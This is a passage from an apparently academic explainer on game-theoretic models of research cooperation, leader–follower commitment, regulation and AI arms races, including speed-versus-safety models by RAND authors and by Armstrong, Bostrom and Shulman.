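The term $(2\beta-1)x_j$ is the effect of the rival's research on firm $i$. The spillover lowers firm $i$'s cost, which adds $2\beta$ to the coefficient, but the research also makes the rival a stronger competitor, which subtracts 1. The rival's research therefore helps firm $i$ only if $\beta$ is above one half.

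A firm that chooses alone looks only at what its research does for its own sales, which is $2-\beta$. Firms that choose research jointly add the effect on the partner:

$$(2-\beta)+(2\beta-1)=1+\beta.$$

This is larger than $2-\beta$ exactly when $\beta>0.5$. Above that point, firms that cooperate do more research than firms that don't, and below it they do less. With invented values ($a-A=10$, $b=1$ and a research cost of $x^2$), the formulas give:

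| Spillover $\beta$ | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Fall in unit cost, separate | Fall in unit cost, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |

If the firms also agree on how much to sell, they do even more research, because they keep more of what it earns. At $\beta=0.8$ each would do 3.78. The technology would be better, but together they would sell only 8.4 units, compared with 10.4 if they cooperated on research alone.

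In an erratum to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) discuss what determines $\beta$. Generic early-stage research spills over more than applied development, and results are easier to reuse in standardised products. The contract also matters, because partners learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them, and a fully integrated laboratory has $\beta=1$. A forecaster should therefore compare joint and separate research across rows of the table as well as within them. If an agreement opens the laboratories to each other and raises $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.8, research rises from 2.63 to 3.13, even though spillovers were small when the firms worked separately.

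Partners with different strengths have more to gain from working together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the European Union's view that joint research is most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute complementary skills or assets. The owners of chips, talent and data are an extreme case because none of them can build anything alone, so they have no separate research that an agreement could slow down.

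Firms can also combine cooperative and noncooperative R&D. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that run joint and separate projects at the same time. The joint share lies between 20 and 80 percent and rises with spillovers, and each kind of research reinforces the other.

The spillover model does not include time or the risk of disaster, so its results concern spending and costs, and a forecaster has to supply the link to dates. Without an agreement, spillovers do not speed up research. In the table, separate firms do less research as $\beta$ rises, and Gan finds that laboratories which all publish their findings at once slow to the coordinated pace.

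### Chips and algorithms as players

The partners may also design different layers of the same technology. *Neuromorphic Co-Design as a Game* (Vineyard, Severa and Aimone, 2023) models this case for neuromorphic computing, which imitates networks of nerve cells. One player designs chips and the other designs algorithms. Each chooses between conventional neural networks and *spiking* ones, whose units send brief pulses. If both choose spiking, each gets a payoff of 5. If both stay conventional, each gets 2. If only one chooses spiking, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.

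It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose spiking, and also for everyone to choose conventional. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses spiking with probability one third. When Vineyard and colleagues raise the reward for joint success from 5 to 50, that probability falls to about 2 percent. They conclude that a breakthrough in chips or algorithms would not be enough to draw in the other side.

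That conclusion is doubtful. A player is indifferent when she thinks the other side will choose spiking with exactly the mixed probability. With a reward of 5, a chip designer should choose spiking if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the algorithm designers will. With a reward of 50, the threshold falls to one in 48. A bigger reward should therefore make it easier to get both sides to choose spiking.

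Vineyard and colleagues call their model cooperative, but its players choose independently and cannot make binding agreements. If they could, they would agree on spiking and receive 5 each, regardless of what each expected the other to do. Vineyard and colleagues made up the payoffs to illustrate the structure and did not test the model on data about chips, algorithms or research spending. The model can explain why a promising technology might stall for lack of a partner, but forecasters can't use it to determine whether neuromorphic computing has stalled for that reason.

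### Agreements without a court

Chip and algorithm designers can sign a contract and sue if it is broken, but no court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the objection that, without such enforcement, each state would be too tempted to break an agreement to get ahead. It argues that the temptation depends on how much defecting first would raise a state's chance of winning and how much danger the agreement removes.

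*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that an agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. It discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. For this plan to work, each country would have to prefer complying with the agreement for eleven years.

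The best answer to the objection is a bargain that both sides want to keep even with no court to enforce it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a bargain. Two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and one of them starts ahead. Nobody knows which discovery will bring "transformative AI", which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

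Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the frontrunner makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The frontrunner is certain to win, the laggard gets knowledge without doing the research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

Whether the frontrunner and the laggard both prefer this bargain to a race depends on the gap between them. If everyday AI discoveries are worth little, a large enough lead prevents a race, because a laggard that is far behind gives up or accepts the bargain. If they are worth a lot, no gap prevents a race. For values in between, when the stakes of winning are high, the gap may have to be "neither too large nor too small" to prevent a race. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers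 to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of two, both keep the bargain. At three or more, the frontrunner is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Lower stakes can make this worse. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, then whatever the gap, the laggard would accept the bargain but the frontrunner would not share, because it had too little to fear from a race.

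It may seem simpler for the frontrunner to pay the laggard to stay out. But if the laggard stops researching and receives only money, the gap grows until the frontrunner has no more reason to pay. The laggard sees this coming and starts racing earlier, the frontrunner expects that and stops paying earlier still, and the deal can unravel from the end back to the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. (For some values of the parameters, though, only payments work.)

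The possibility of secret research does not always prevent a deal either. Stafford and Trager model a laggard that can research in secret and find that it would sometimes choose not to, for example when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do a lot of damage. In other cases it would cheat, and the frontrunner would refuse to share because it expects this.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. States that could have built a bomb within about a decade pressed for that access, which fits the idea that a laggard must be close enough to the leader to bargain. But the weapons already existed, security guarantees also played a part, and Stafford and Trager cite evidence that civilian assistance made some recipients more likely to seek weapons.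 The treaty shows that states can strike such a bargain, but it is weak evidence that the size of the gap between leader and laggard determined the outcome.

Handing over knowledge is also harder than the model assumes. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies when states share nuclear safety technology with rivals. It argues that for complex technologies, scientists must build trust through close cooperation before they can pass on practical know-how without giving away secrets. Nobody can yet say how many "discoveries" separate the United States from China, so a forecaster can't check whether they are at the right distance.

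Even if they are, the bargain would hardly change when the breakthrough arrives. The frontrunner keeps researching at the same rate, so the only speed lost is what a laggard would have added after catching up. With the numbers in Stafford and Trager's example and a gap of two, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average under the bargain and about 23.5 in a race. The bargain also cuts the expected number of accidents before the breakthrough by almost half.

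## The leader–follower form: who commits first and what it changes

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, neither state can bind itself, so each has to prefer keeping the bargain at every step. The leader–follower form lets one player bind itself before the others choose, which gives it more influence because the others have to adapt to what it has done.

### Solving the game backwards

Suppose two laboratories sell similar AI services, and effort by either lowers the price for both. Laboratory $i$ chooses effort $x_i$ and earns $x_i(12-x_1-x_2)$, the same payoff the two bakers had. Laboratory 1 commits to its effort first, and laboratory 2 sees that choice before making its own.

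We start with laboratory 2, which moves last. Its best response is the bakers' rule, $x_2=(12-x_1)/2$. Laboratory 1 can work this out too, so we insert the best response into laboratory 1's payoff:

$$x_1\left(12-x_1-\frac{12-x_1}{2}\right)=\frac{x_1(12-x_1)}{2}.$$

Laboratory 1's payoff is highest at $x_1=6$, and laboratory 2 responds with 3. The payoffs are 18 and 9, compared with 16 each when both choose 4 simultaneously. Laboratory 1 chooses a larger amount as leader because each unit it adds makes laboratory 2 cut its own amount by half a unit, so the price falls only half as far as it would if laboratory 2's amount were fixed.

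Mathematicians call this a *bilevel optimisation*, a problem with another problem nested inside it:

$$\max_{x_1} f_1(x_1,x_2^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_2^*\in\arg\max_{x_2} f_2(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two payoffs, and "arg max" means the choice or choices that give the highest payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that leader–follower games and bilevel problems can each be written as the other, so methods for bilevel problems also solve leader–follower games. When the algebra is too hard, a computer can try a choice for the leader, train the follower against it until the follower stops improving, then adjust the leader's choice and repeat.

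The follower may have several equally good responses. If a fine makes breaking a rule exactly as profitable as keeping it, a modeler can assume either that laboratories comply (the optimistic view) or that they don't (the pessimistic view). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Game with a hierarchy structure* takes the pessimistic view and looks for the best result the leader can guarantee. It warns that small changes in the follower's payoffs can change this result greatly. A slight error in estimating laboratories' profits can therefore lead to a badly wrong forecast of how they will react to a fine.

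### What commitment is worth

The *value of commitment* is what a player gains by moving first instead of simultaneously. In the example it is 18 − 16 = 2. In the two-laboratory race, where efforts are complements, the leader slowed down slightly, and the gains look quite different:

| Game | Total effort, simultaneous | Total effort, with a leader | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
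| Shared market (substitutes) | 8 | 9 | 2 | −7 |
| Race for a prize (complements) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In the race, the follower gains about twelve times as much as the leader, so each laboratory would prefer the other to commit first. If both wait, they end up playing the simultaneous game. The gains are small because the follower matches only about a fifth of the leader's slowdown.

*First and Second Mover Advantage in Asymmetric Price Duopoly* studies two firms with different costs that compete on price, and finds that one of them may gain more by leading than by following, even when prices are complements. Forecasting which laboratory will try to lead therefore requires knowing how the laboratories differ as well as how they react to each other.

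The same logic applies when a laboratory decides when to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that push a technology forward until they choose to stop. How the second firm responds when the first stops depends on whether their technologies are complementary. If they are, the first firm's early stop reduces what the second gains from further progress. If they aren't, the early stop doesn't change the second firm's proportional gain from going further, so it gives that firm no reason to stop early too.

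The leader may gain more by committing to a rule that bases its action on the follower's, instead of committing to a single action as it has so far. Laboratory 1 could announce that it will choose 6 if laboratory 2 does almost nothing, and otherwise 12, which would drive the price to zero. If laboratory 1 is truly bound by this rule, laboratory 2 does almost nothing and laboratory 1 earns almost 36. This resembles Tom's empty threat to flood the square with buns, except that laboratory 1 would have to carry out its threat.

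The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses games of this kind to model penalties and rewards, and shows that a leader can guarantee itself at least as much with a rule as with a fixed action. A state can often commit to such a rule for companies on its own territory by passing a law that its courts enforce, but it has much less power to do so for a foreign laboratory.

### Seeing the first move

Committing first benefits the leader only if the follower can see the leader's choice. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees removes the first mover's advantage.

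Suppose laboratory 2 receives a report of laboratory 1's effort that is nearly always right, but any level of effort could produce any report. If laboratory 2 is sure that laboratory 1 will choose 6, it will treat a report of 4.5 as an error and still choose 3. Laboratory 1 then does better by choosing 4.5, so efforts of 6 and 3 are no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither laboratory randomises is the one where both choose 4.

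The result depends on that last condition. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium close to the leader–follower outcome when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a similar game, which differed in how reliable the second mover's information was. Experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction. Small errors in what laboratories know about one another are therefore probably not enough to rule out leadership.

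The cost of observing the leader may matter more. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader's action, then in many standard games the payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it at all. A follower that is certain what it would see won't pay to check, and a leader that knows nobody is checking has no reason to keep its word. So a laboratory that wants to lead should make its commitments free for rivals to check, for example by paying for the inspections itself.

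### Being ahead is not the same as leading

A Stackelberg leader is a player that has made a visible choice it can't easily take back. In discussions of AI, it can be confused with the frontrunner, the laboratory with the most capable systems. A laboratory in third place can also be a Stackelberg leader, and the frontrunner is one only if its rivals can see its plans and it would find them hard to reverse.

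A data-centre investment comes closest to meeting both conditions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and nobody can undo what is already built. But a data centre commits a laboratory only to having chips. The laboratory can still decide how many to use for research, which sets the pace in Gan's model. Rivals may also be signing contracts at the same time, in which case none of them sees the others' choices before making its own.

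*Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* (2025) gives a numerical example in which an international company commits to its research and capacity investments and a local firm responds. When the two invest simultaneously, their investment paths lie between the leader's higher path and the follower's lower one. Whether AI laboratories would respond in this way depends on whether their investments are substitutes. A rival might respond to a large chip order by giving up some of the market, or its investors might decide that they need to spend more.

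A published safety policy is easy to see, but the laboratory that wrote it can usually change it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and, as Gan points out, does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Audits may help outsiders see whether a company keeps its promises about safety, but the company would not be a leader on speed, because the accord does not commit it to any pace.

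Even a binding promise to slow down might achieve little, because the other laboratories in Gan's model only partly match the slowdown. He adds that under some prize structures, rivals might not reinforce restraint at all. Forecasters should therefore be doubtful when a company says that its own restraint will slow the industry.

A laboratory that trains a model in secret can't get back the time and computing power it has spent, but its rivals can respond only to what they think it is doing. While the run is secret, the game is effectively simultaneous, however far ahead the laboratory is. The laboratory can become a leader once it shows the model to others.

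Secrecy can also weaken an agreement between states to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret programme needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. This leaves the other country less time to react, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Under the paper's assumptions, once the time to react falls below 6.89 months, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring than the two countries are willing to pay for.

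A frontrunner can also lead players who aren't its rivals. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a laboratory commits to a policy for releasing a model that can find security flaws in software. Defenders and attackers then respond, using whatever access the policy gives them. The laboratory can lead because it controls access that both sides want, but it still has to stick to its policy after seeing how they respond.

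### Regulators and laboratories

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models a regulator and an AI company as players in a leader–follower game. The company chooses a strategy $\pi$, covering investment, research and deployment, and the regulator chooses rules $\omega$. The strategy determines the quality of the company's AI, $\mu(\pi)$, measured by performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security. The rules impose a cost $c$ that depends on this quality. The company maximises its return $J$, and the regulator minimises a loss $L$ from the risks of AI.

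If the regulator leads, it solves

$$\min_{\omega} L(\mu(\pi^*),\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi} J\bigl(\mu(\pi),c(\mu(\pi),\omega)\bigr).$$

If the company leads, it picks the strategy with the highest return, knowing which rules the regulator will write in response to each one.

Zhang and colleagues want companies to lead in ordinary civil uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators can't easily foresee what will be invented. They want the regulator to lead in military and safety-critical uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars. They also want the regulator to lead for systems above some capability threshold, since nobody yet has satisfactory ways to prevent their misuse or align them with human values. They do not say where the threshold lies, or whether the type of use or the capability threshold takes precedence when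 the two conflict.

They do not specify $J$ or $L$, they refer readers elsewhere for the conditions under which an equilibrium exists, and they leave computing it to future work. They announce a case study of self-driving cars but end by listing it as future work too. We therefore can't use their framework to work out how much the two settings would differ, or whether AI would be safer or slower in either.

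A forecaster also has to find out who actually commits first, because Zhang and colleagues assign the lead according to which order they think would be better for society. If a regulator takes five years to write rules for medical AI, companies will lead in medicine, even if that is dangerous.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, fill in the functions and solve the game. A regulator sets minimum levels of safety. A "generalist" then builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. In their simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally:

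| Minimum safety (generalist, specialist) | Safety after each stage | Payoffs (generalist, specialist) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.188, 0.188 |
| None, 0.49 | 0, 0.49 | 0.245, 0.005 |
| 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.250, 0.250 |

In the second row, the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below what the two would have achieved anyway. Safety falls because the generalist now does nothing, knowing the specialist will still find it barely worthwhile to do all the work. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, there is always some weak minimum for the specialist that lowers safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

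The third row shows how regulation can help both companies. Without it, if the generalist brought safety to 0.50, the specialist would stop at 0.75, and the generalist would earn less than it does in the unregulated outcome. The law lets each company rely on the other to do its part. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation, though they may also want it to burden their competitors.

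Laufer and colleagues take the minimum levels as given and assume strict penalties for non-compliance. A regulator that might later relax its rules would not be committed to them, and companies would plan for that possibility. Forecasters can still use the example to check whether developers of general-purpose models cut their own safety work after a law targets only the companies that adapt them.

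### One transition under all three sets of rules

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the new energy transformation strategy of the automobile industry*, solve a single model of technological change under all three forms. Their players are traditional car manufacturers, makers of new-energy vehicles (mostly electric cars and hybrids) and local governments. The players' efforts $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ build up an index $x$ of how far the industry has changed, which decays if nobody maintains it. With the numbers from their simulation, the index changes at the rate

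$$2(E_1+E_2+E_3)-0.2x,$$

total revenue is $3(E_1+E_2+E_3)+2x$, and each player's effort costs $E_i^2$. The two groups of companies receive 30 percent of the revenue each, and the government receives 40 percent. All discount the future at a rate of 0.8.

One more unit of effort brings in 3 immediately and adds 2 to the index. Each unit of the index is worth 2 in present value, so the total benefit is 7. A company that receives 30 percent of this benefit counts 2.1, so it raises its effort to 1.05, where the extra cost, $2E$, equals 2.1. The government counts 2.8 and chooses 1.40. Under a joint plan, everyone counts the full 7 and chooses 3.50.

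In the leader–follower version, the government first announces what share of the companies' costs it will pay. Its best choice is about 45 percent, which raises each company's effort to 1.93. The last two columns of the table follow from the equations, with the index starting at 5:

| Rules | Effort (traditional, new-energy, government) | Level at which the index settles | Periods until the index reaches 30 |
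|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice | 1.05, 1.05, 1.40 | 35 | 9.0 |
| Government leads with a subsidy | 1.93, 1.93, 1.40 | 52.5 | 3.7 |
| Joint plan | 3.50, 3.50, 3.50 | 105 | 1.4 |

The joint plan is the fastest here, but it was the slowest in the two-laboratory race. The difference arises because Li and colleagues assume that each player's effort increases everyone's income, so players who choose separately do too little, whereas the racing laboratories did too much.

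Between the first two rows, the government gains both the first move and a subsidy, and neither would change anything alone. Without the subsidy, moving first would have no effect because no player's best effort in this model depends on what the others do. Without the first move, the government would take the companies' efforts as given and choose not to pay a subsidy. A forecaster should therefore expect the faster transition only if companies believe the government will still pay the subsidy when their bills are due.

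Li and colleagues also find that giving companies a larger share of the revenue slows the transition. The companies have more reason to make an effort, but the government has less reason to subsidise them, and the second effect is stronger.

The ranking follows from the model's structure, but the sizes of the gaps depend on normalised values that Li and colleagues chose in line with earlier simulations rather than estimated. The index is also not a market share or anything else a forecaster can measure, so she can't turn "3.7 periods" into a date.

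Their case study is Changan Automobile, a Chinese manufacturer that moved from conventional cars towards electric ones. Its research spending rose from 4.5 billion yuan in 2019 to 10.1 billion in 2024, which they present as an example of effort under government support. But its revenue also more than doubled, from 70.6 to 159.7 billion yuan, so research spending was about 6.3 percent of revenue in both years. Without a comparable company that received no subsidy, we can't tell how much of the spending the government's policy caused.

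## One-time choices between speed and safety

Many models of AI competition take the conflict form and let each player decide only once whether to hurry or be careful. These models leave out pausing and retaliation, which take time, but they are the simplest way to see how a technology's danger changes the incentive to race for it.

### Four games from two numbers

In an invented example, two states want a technology worth 10 to whoever gets it first. Each can hold back or race. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 5. If only one races, it is certain to get 10 and the other gets 0. Racing can also cause a disaster that harms both states equally, so we subtract an expected loss from each state's payoff, $c$ if one state races and $C$ if both do.

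If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 by holding back too and $10-c$ by racing, so racing is better when $c$ is below 5. If the rival races, the state gets $-c$ by holding back and $5-C$ by racing, so racing is better when $C-c$ is below 5. In this second case the state faces the danger $c$ even if it holds back, so only the danger added by its own racing, $C-c$, can deter it.

| $c$, $C$ | Both hold back | One races (racer, other) | Both race | Equilibrium | Name |
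|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 8, −2 | 1, 1 | Both race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6, 8 | 5, 5 | 4, −6 | −3, −3 | Both hold back, or both race | Stag hunt |
| 2, 10 | 5, 5 | 8, −2 | −5, −5 | One races, the other holds back | Chicken |
| 6, 14 | 5, 5 | 4, −6 | −9, −9 | Both hold back | Restraint is dominant |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 5. In the *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, each state wants to do what the other does. In *chicken*, named after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves, each state wants to race only if the other doesn't. If neither can tell which will give way, each may race with probability one half, which is also an equilibrium, and both then race a quarter of the time. With the numbers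 in the last row, neither state has any reason to race.

To tell which game the states are playing, a forecaster needs to know both how dangerous an all-out race would be ($C$) and how much danger one racer would create alone ($c$). If $C$ is 8, the game is chicken when $c$ is 2, a prisoner's dilemma when $c$ is 4 and a stag hunt when $c$ is 6. If the disaster would come from whichever system first reaches a certain capability, a second racer adds little danger, so $C$ is close to $c$ and the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If each project can go wrong independently, like two laboratories that both keep a dangerous virus, $C$ is about twice $c$. Racing is then the better choice when $c$ is below 5, whether or not the rival races, and restraint is better when $c$ is above 5.

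### Two RAND models of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first country to reach AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability $x < 1/2$. If one or both countries accelerate, each country loses $c$.

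In this model $C$ equals $c$, so a country whose rival accelerates always does best to accelerate too, as in Tan's analysis. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating pays when

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

With $A=10$, $B=0$ and $x=0$, the left side is 5, as in the example above. If the slower country still came first one time in five, the left side would be 3. A forecaster applying the model therefore has to estimate how much acceleration improves a country's chances, as well as how large the prize is.

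When the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When $c$ is larger than the left side, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Restraint is then stable if each country trusts the other to hold back, so Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the United States and China to verify each other's pace.

Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic because in their model it would require the slower country to be more likely to win. This requirement follows from their assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. In the third row of the table, a second racer adds 8 to the expected loss, so the game is chicken even though the faster country always wins. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a larger loss from two racers would change the game. A forecaster who expects a larger loss therefore can't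 conclude from their paper that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

They also consider what countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Each country still picks one pace and keeps to it. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, so countries earn this income for an average of nine rounds first. Suppose also that racing against a restrained rival would gain a country 3 points when AGI arrives. The country will hold back if the slower pace earns it over a third of a point more per round than racing would. That could happen if customers avoid unreliable systems. If the faster developer earns more before AGI arrives, which seems at least as likely, this income makes restraint harder.

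Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated but sabotage each other in equilibrium. The option of striking first and weapons that come with AGI breakthroughs make the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. This would correspond to raising $c$ above 5 in the table.

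### A small chance of an aggressive rival

Trust matters most in the stag hunt. With the numbers in the table, a state should hold back only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows why a state may not be that sure even if it puts the chance of an aggressive rival at only 5 percent.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two players decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all players would prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few would arm regardless, and neither player knows which kind the other is. Under some conditions, both are certain to arm, even though both very probably would have preferred that neither did.

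An extension of the stag hunt shows how this happens. Suppose each state also gets a private benefit from racing, such as contracts for its industry. The benefit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.05, and only the state itself knows it. There is about a 5 percent chance that a state's benefit is above 1, in which case it races even against a rival that is sure to hold back.

A state with a benefit of 0.9 from racing would hold back if it fully trusted its rival, but a 5 percent chance that the rival will race is enough to make it race too. The same risk makes every state with a benefit above 0.81 race, which raises the chance that the rival races to 23 percent. At 23 percent, every state with a benefit above 0.08 races, which raises the chance to 92 percent. At 92 percent, every state races, although in nine cases out of ten both states would have preferred mutual restraint.

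The chain doesn't always end with every state racing. If the benefit could lie anywhere between −5 and 1.3 (a negative benefit might reflect protests at home), the chance of an aggressive state would still be about 5 percent, but the chance that a state races would settle at 13 percent because far fewer states would be close to indifferent. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many governments are nearly indifferent, which is probably harder to find out than whether any of them is aggressive.

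In chicken, the same fear has the opposite effect, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by holding back. Baliga and Sjöström find that in the stag hunt, unenforceable messages before the decision can make an arms race very unlikely if aggressive players are rare enough.

### How careful a team can afford to be

States and laboratories can usually choose among many degrees of caution, and racing rarely guarantees victory. To model this, we need a *contest function*, a rule that determines each player's chance of winning from all the players' actions. In the memoryless patent race, the contest function made each firm's chance equal to its share of the total hazard rate.

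*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) uses the most extreme rule, under which the highest score always wins. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $x$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $x-s$. The winner builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The *enmity* $e$ ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

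A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. The result also depends on what the teams know about capability.

First suppose that no team knows even its own capability, perhaps because nobody knows how hard AI is to build. All then choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it is now less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance at

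$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams make this level fall, because each team is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from a slightly better score stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s=x/(en-e+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take less care than stronger ones.

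If all information is public, only the leader's margin $\Delta$ over the second-best team matters. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team must reduce its own safety to $s-\Delta$, which is also its expected payoff from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it expects $(1-e)s$. Overtaking therefore brings no gain as long as $s\le\Delta/e$, so $\Delta/e$ is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With full enmity ($e=1$) and a lead of 0.3, the winner has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

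With $\mu=2$, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a team can't respond to its own weakness or to a close rival if it doesn't know about them. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is never worse than the other two conditions, but the ranking of those two can change. With two teams, $\mu=0.5$ and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if all capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

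Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk either. If each team knows only its own capability, $\mu$ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

These percentages depend heavily on how bad a disaster is. Armstrong and colleagues assume it is never worse than defeat by a hated enemy. Suppose instead that the gap between victory and disaster is twice the gap between victory and such a defeat. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level then doubles, and the risk for five teams with full enmity falls from 60 to 20 percent. The model also doesn't include time, so a forecaster can use it to think about how safe the first powerful AI will be but not about when it will arrive.

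### When knowing the rival's strength is dangerous

The rule that the best score always wins leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a logistic contest function. If two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and no longer enmity. The number $m$ is the race's *decisiveness*. At $m=0$ the outcome is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at $m=1$ and 65 percent at $m=6$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

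More decisive races are usually more dangerous because states gain more by sacrificing safety. It is still at least as safe for states to know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, as for each to know only its own. But whether it is safer for states to also know each other's capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' numerical example with strong enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, $m$, is above about 6.

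When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide and take fewer precautions if it is narrow. As luck matters more, close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners, so the danger of a publicly close race shrinks quickly. If states know only their own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states that gamble, and it shrinks more slowly. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how reliably the stronger competitor wins before she can say whether publishing the results of AI capability tests will calm a race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, players are instead uncertain about each other's intentions, and learning that a rival is peaceful would help them.

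Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's carelessness adds to the risk, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is total, and both states contribute equally to the risk, safety is half what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted. A state's own precautions now protect it less when it wins. They also make its rival's victory safer, but a state with total enmity places no value on that.

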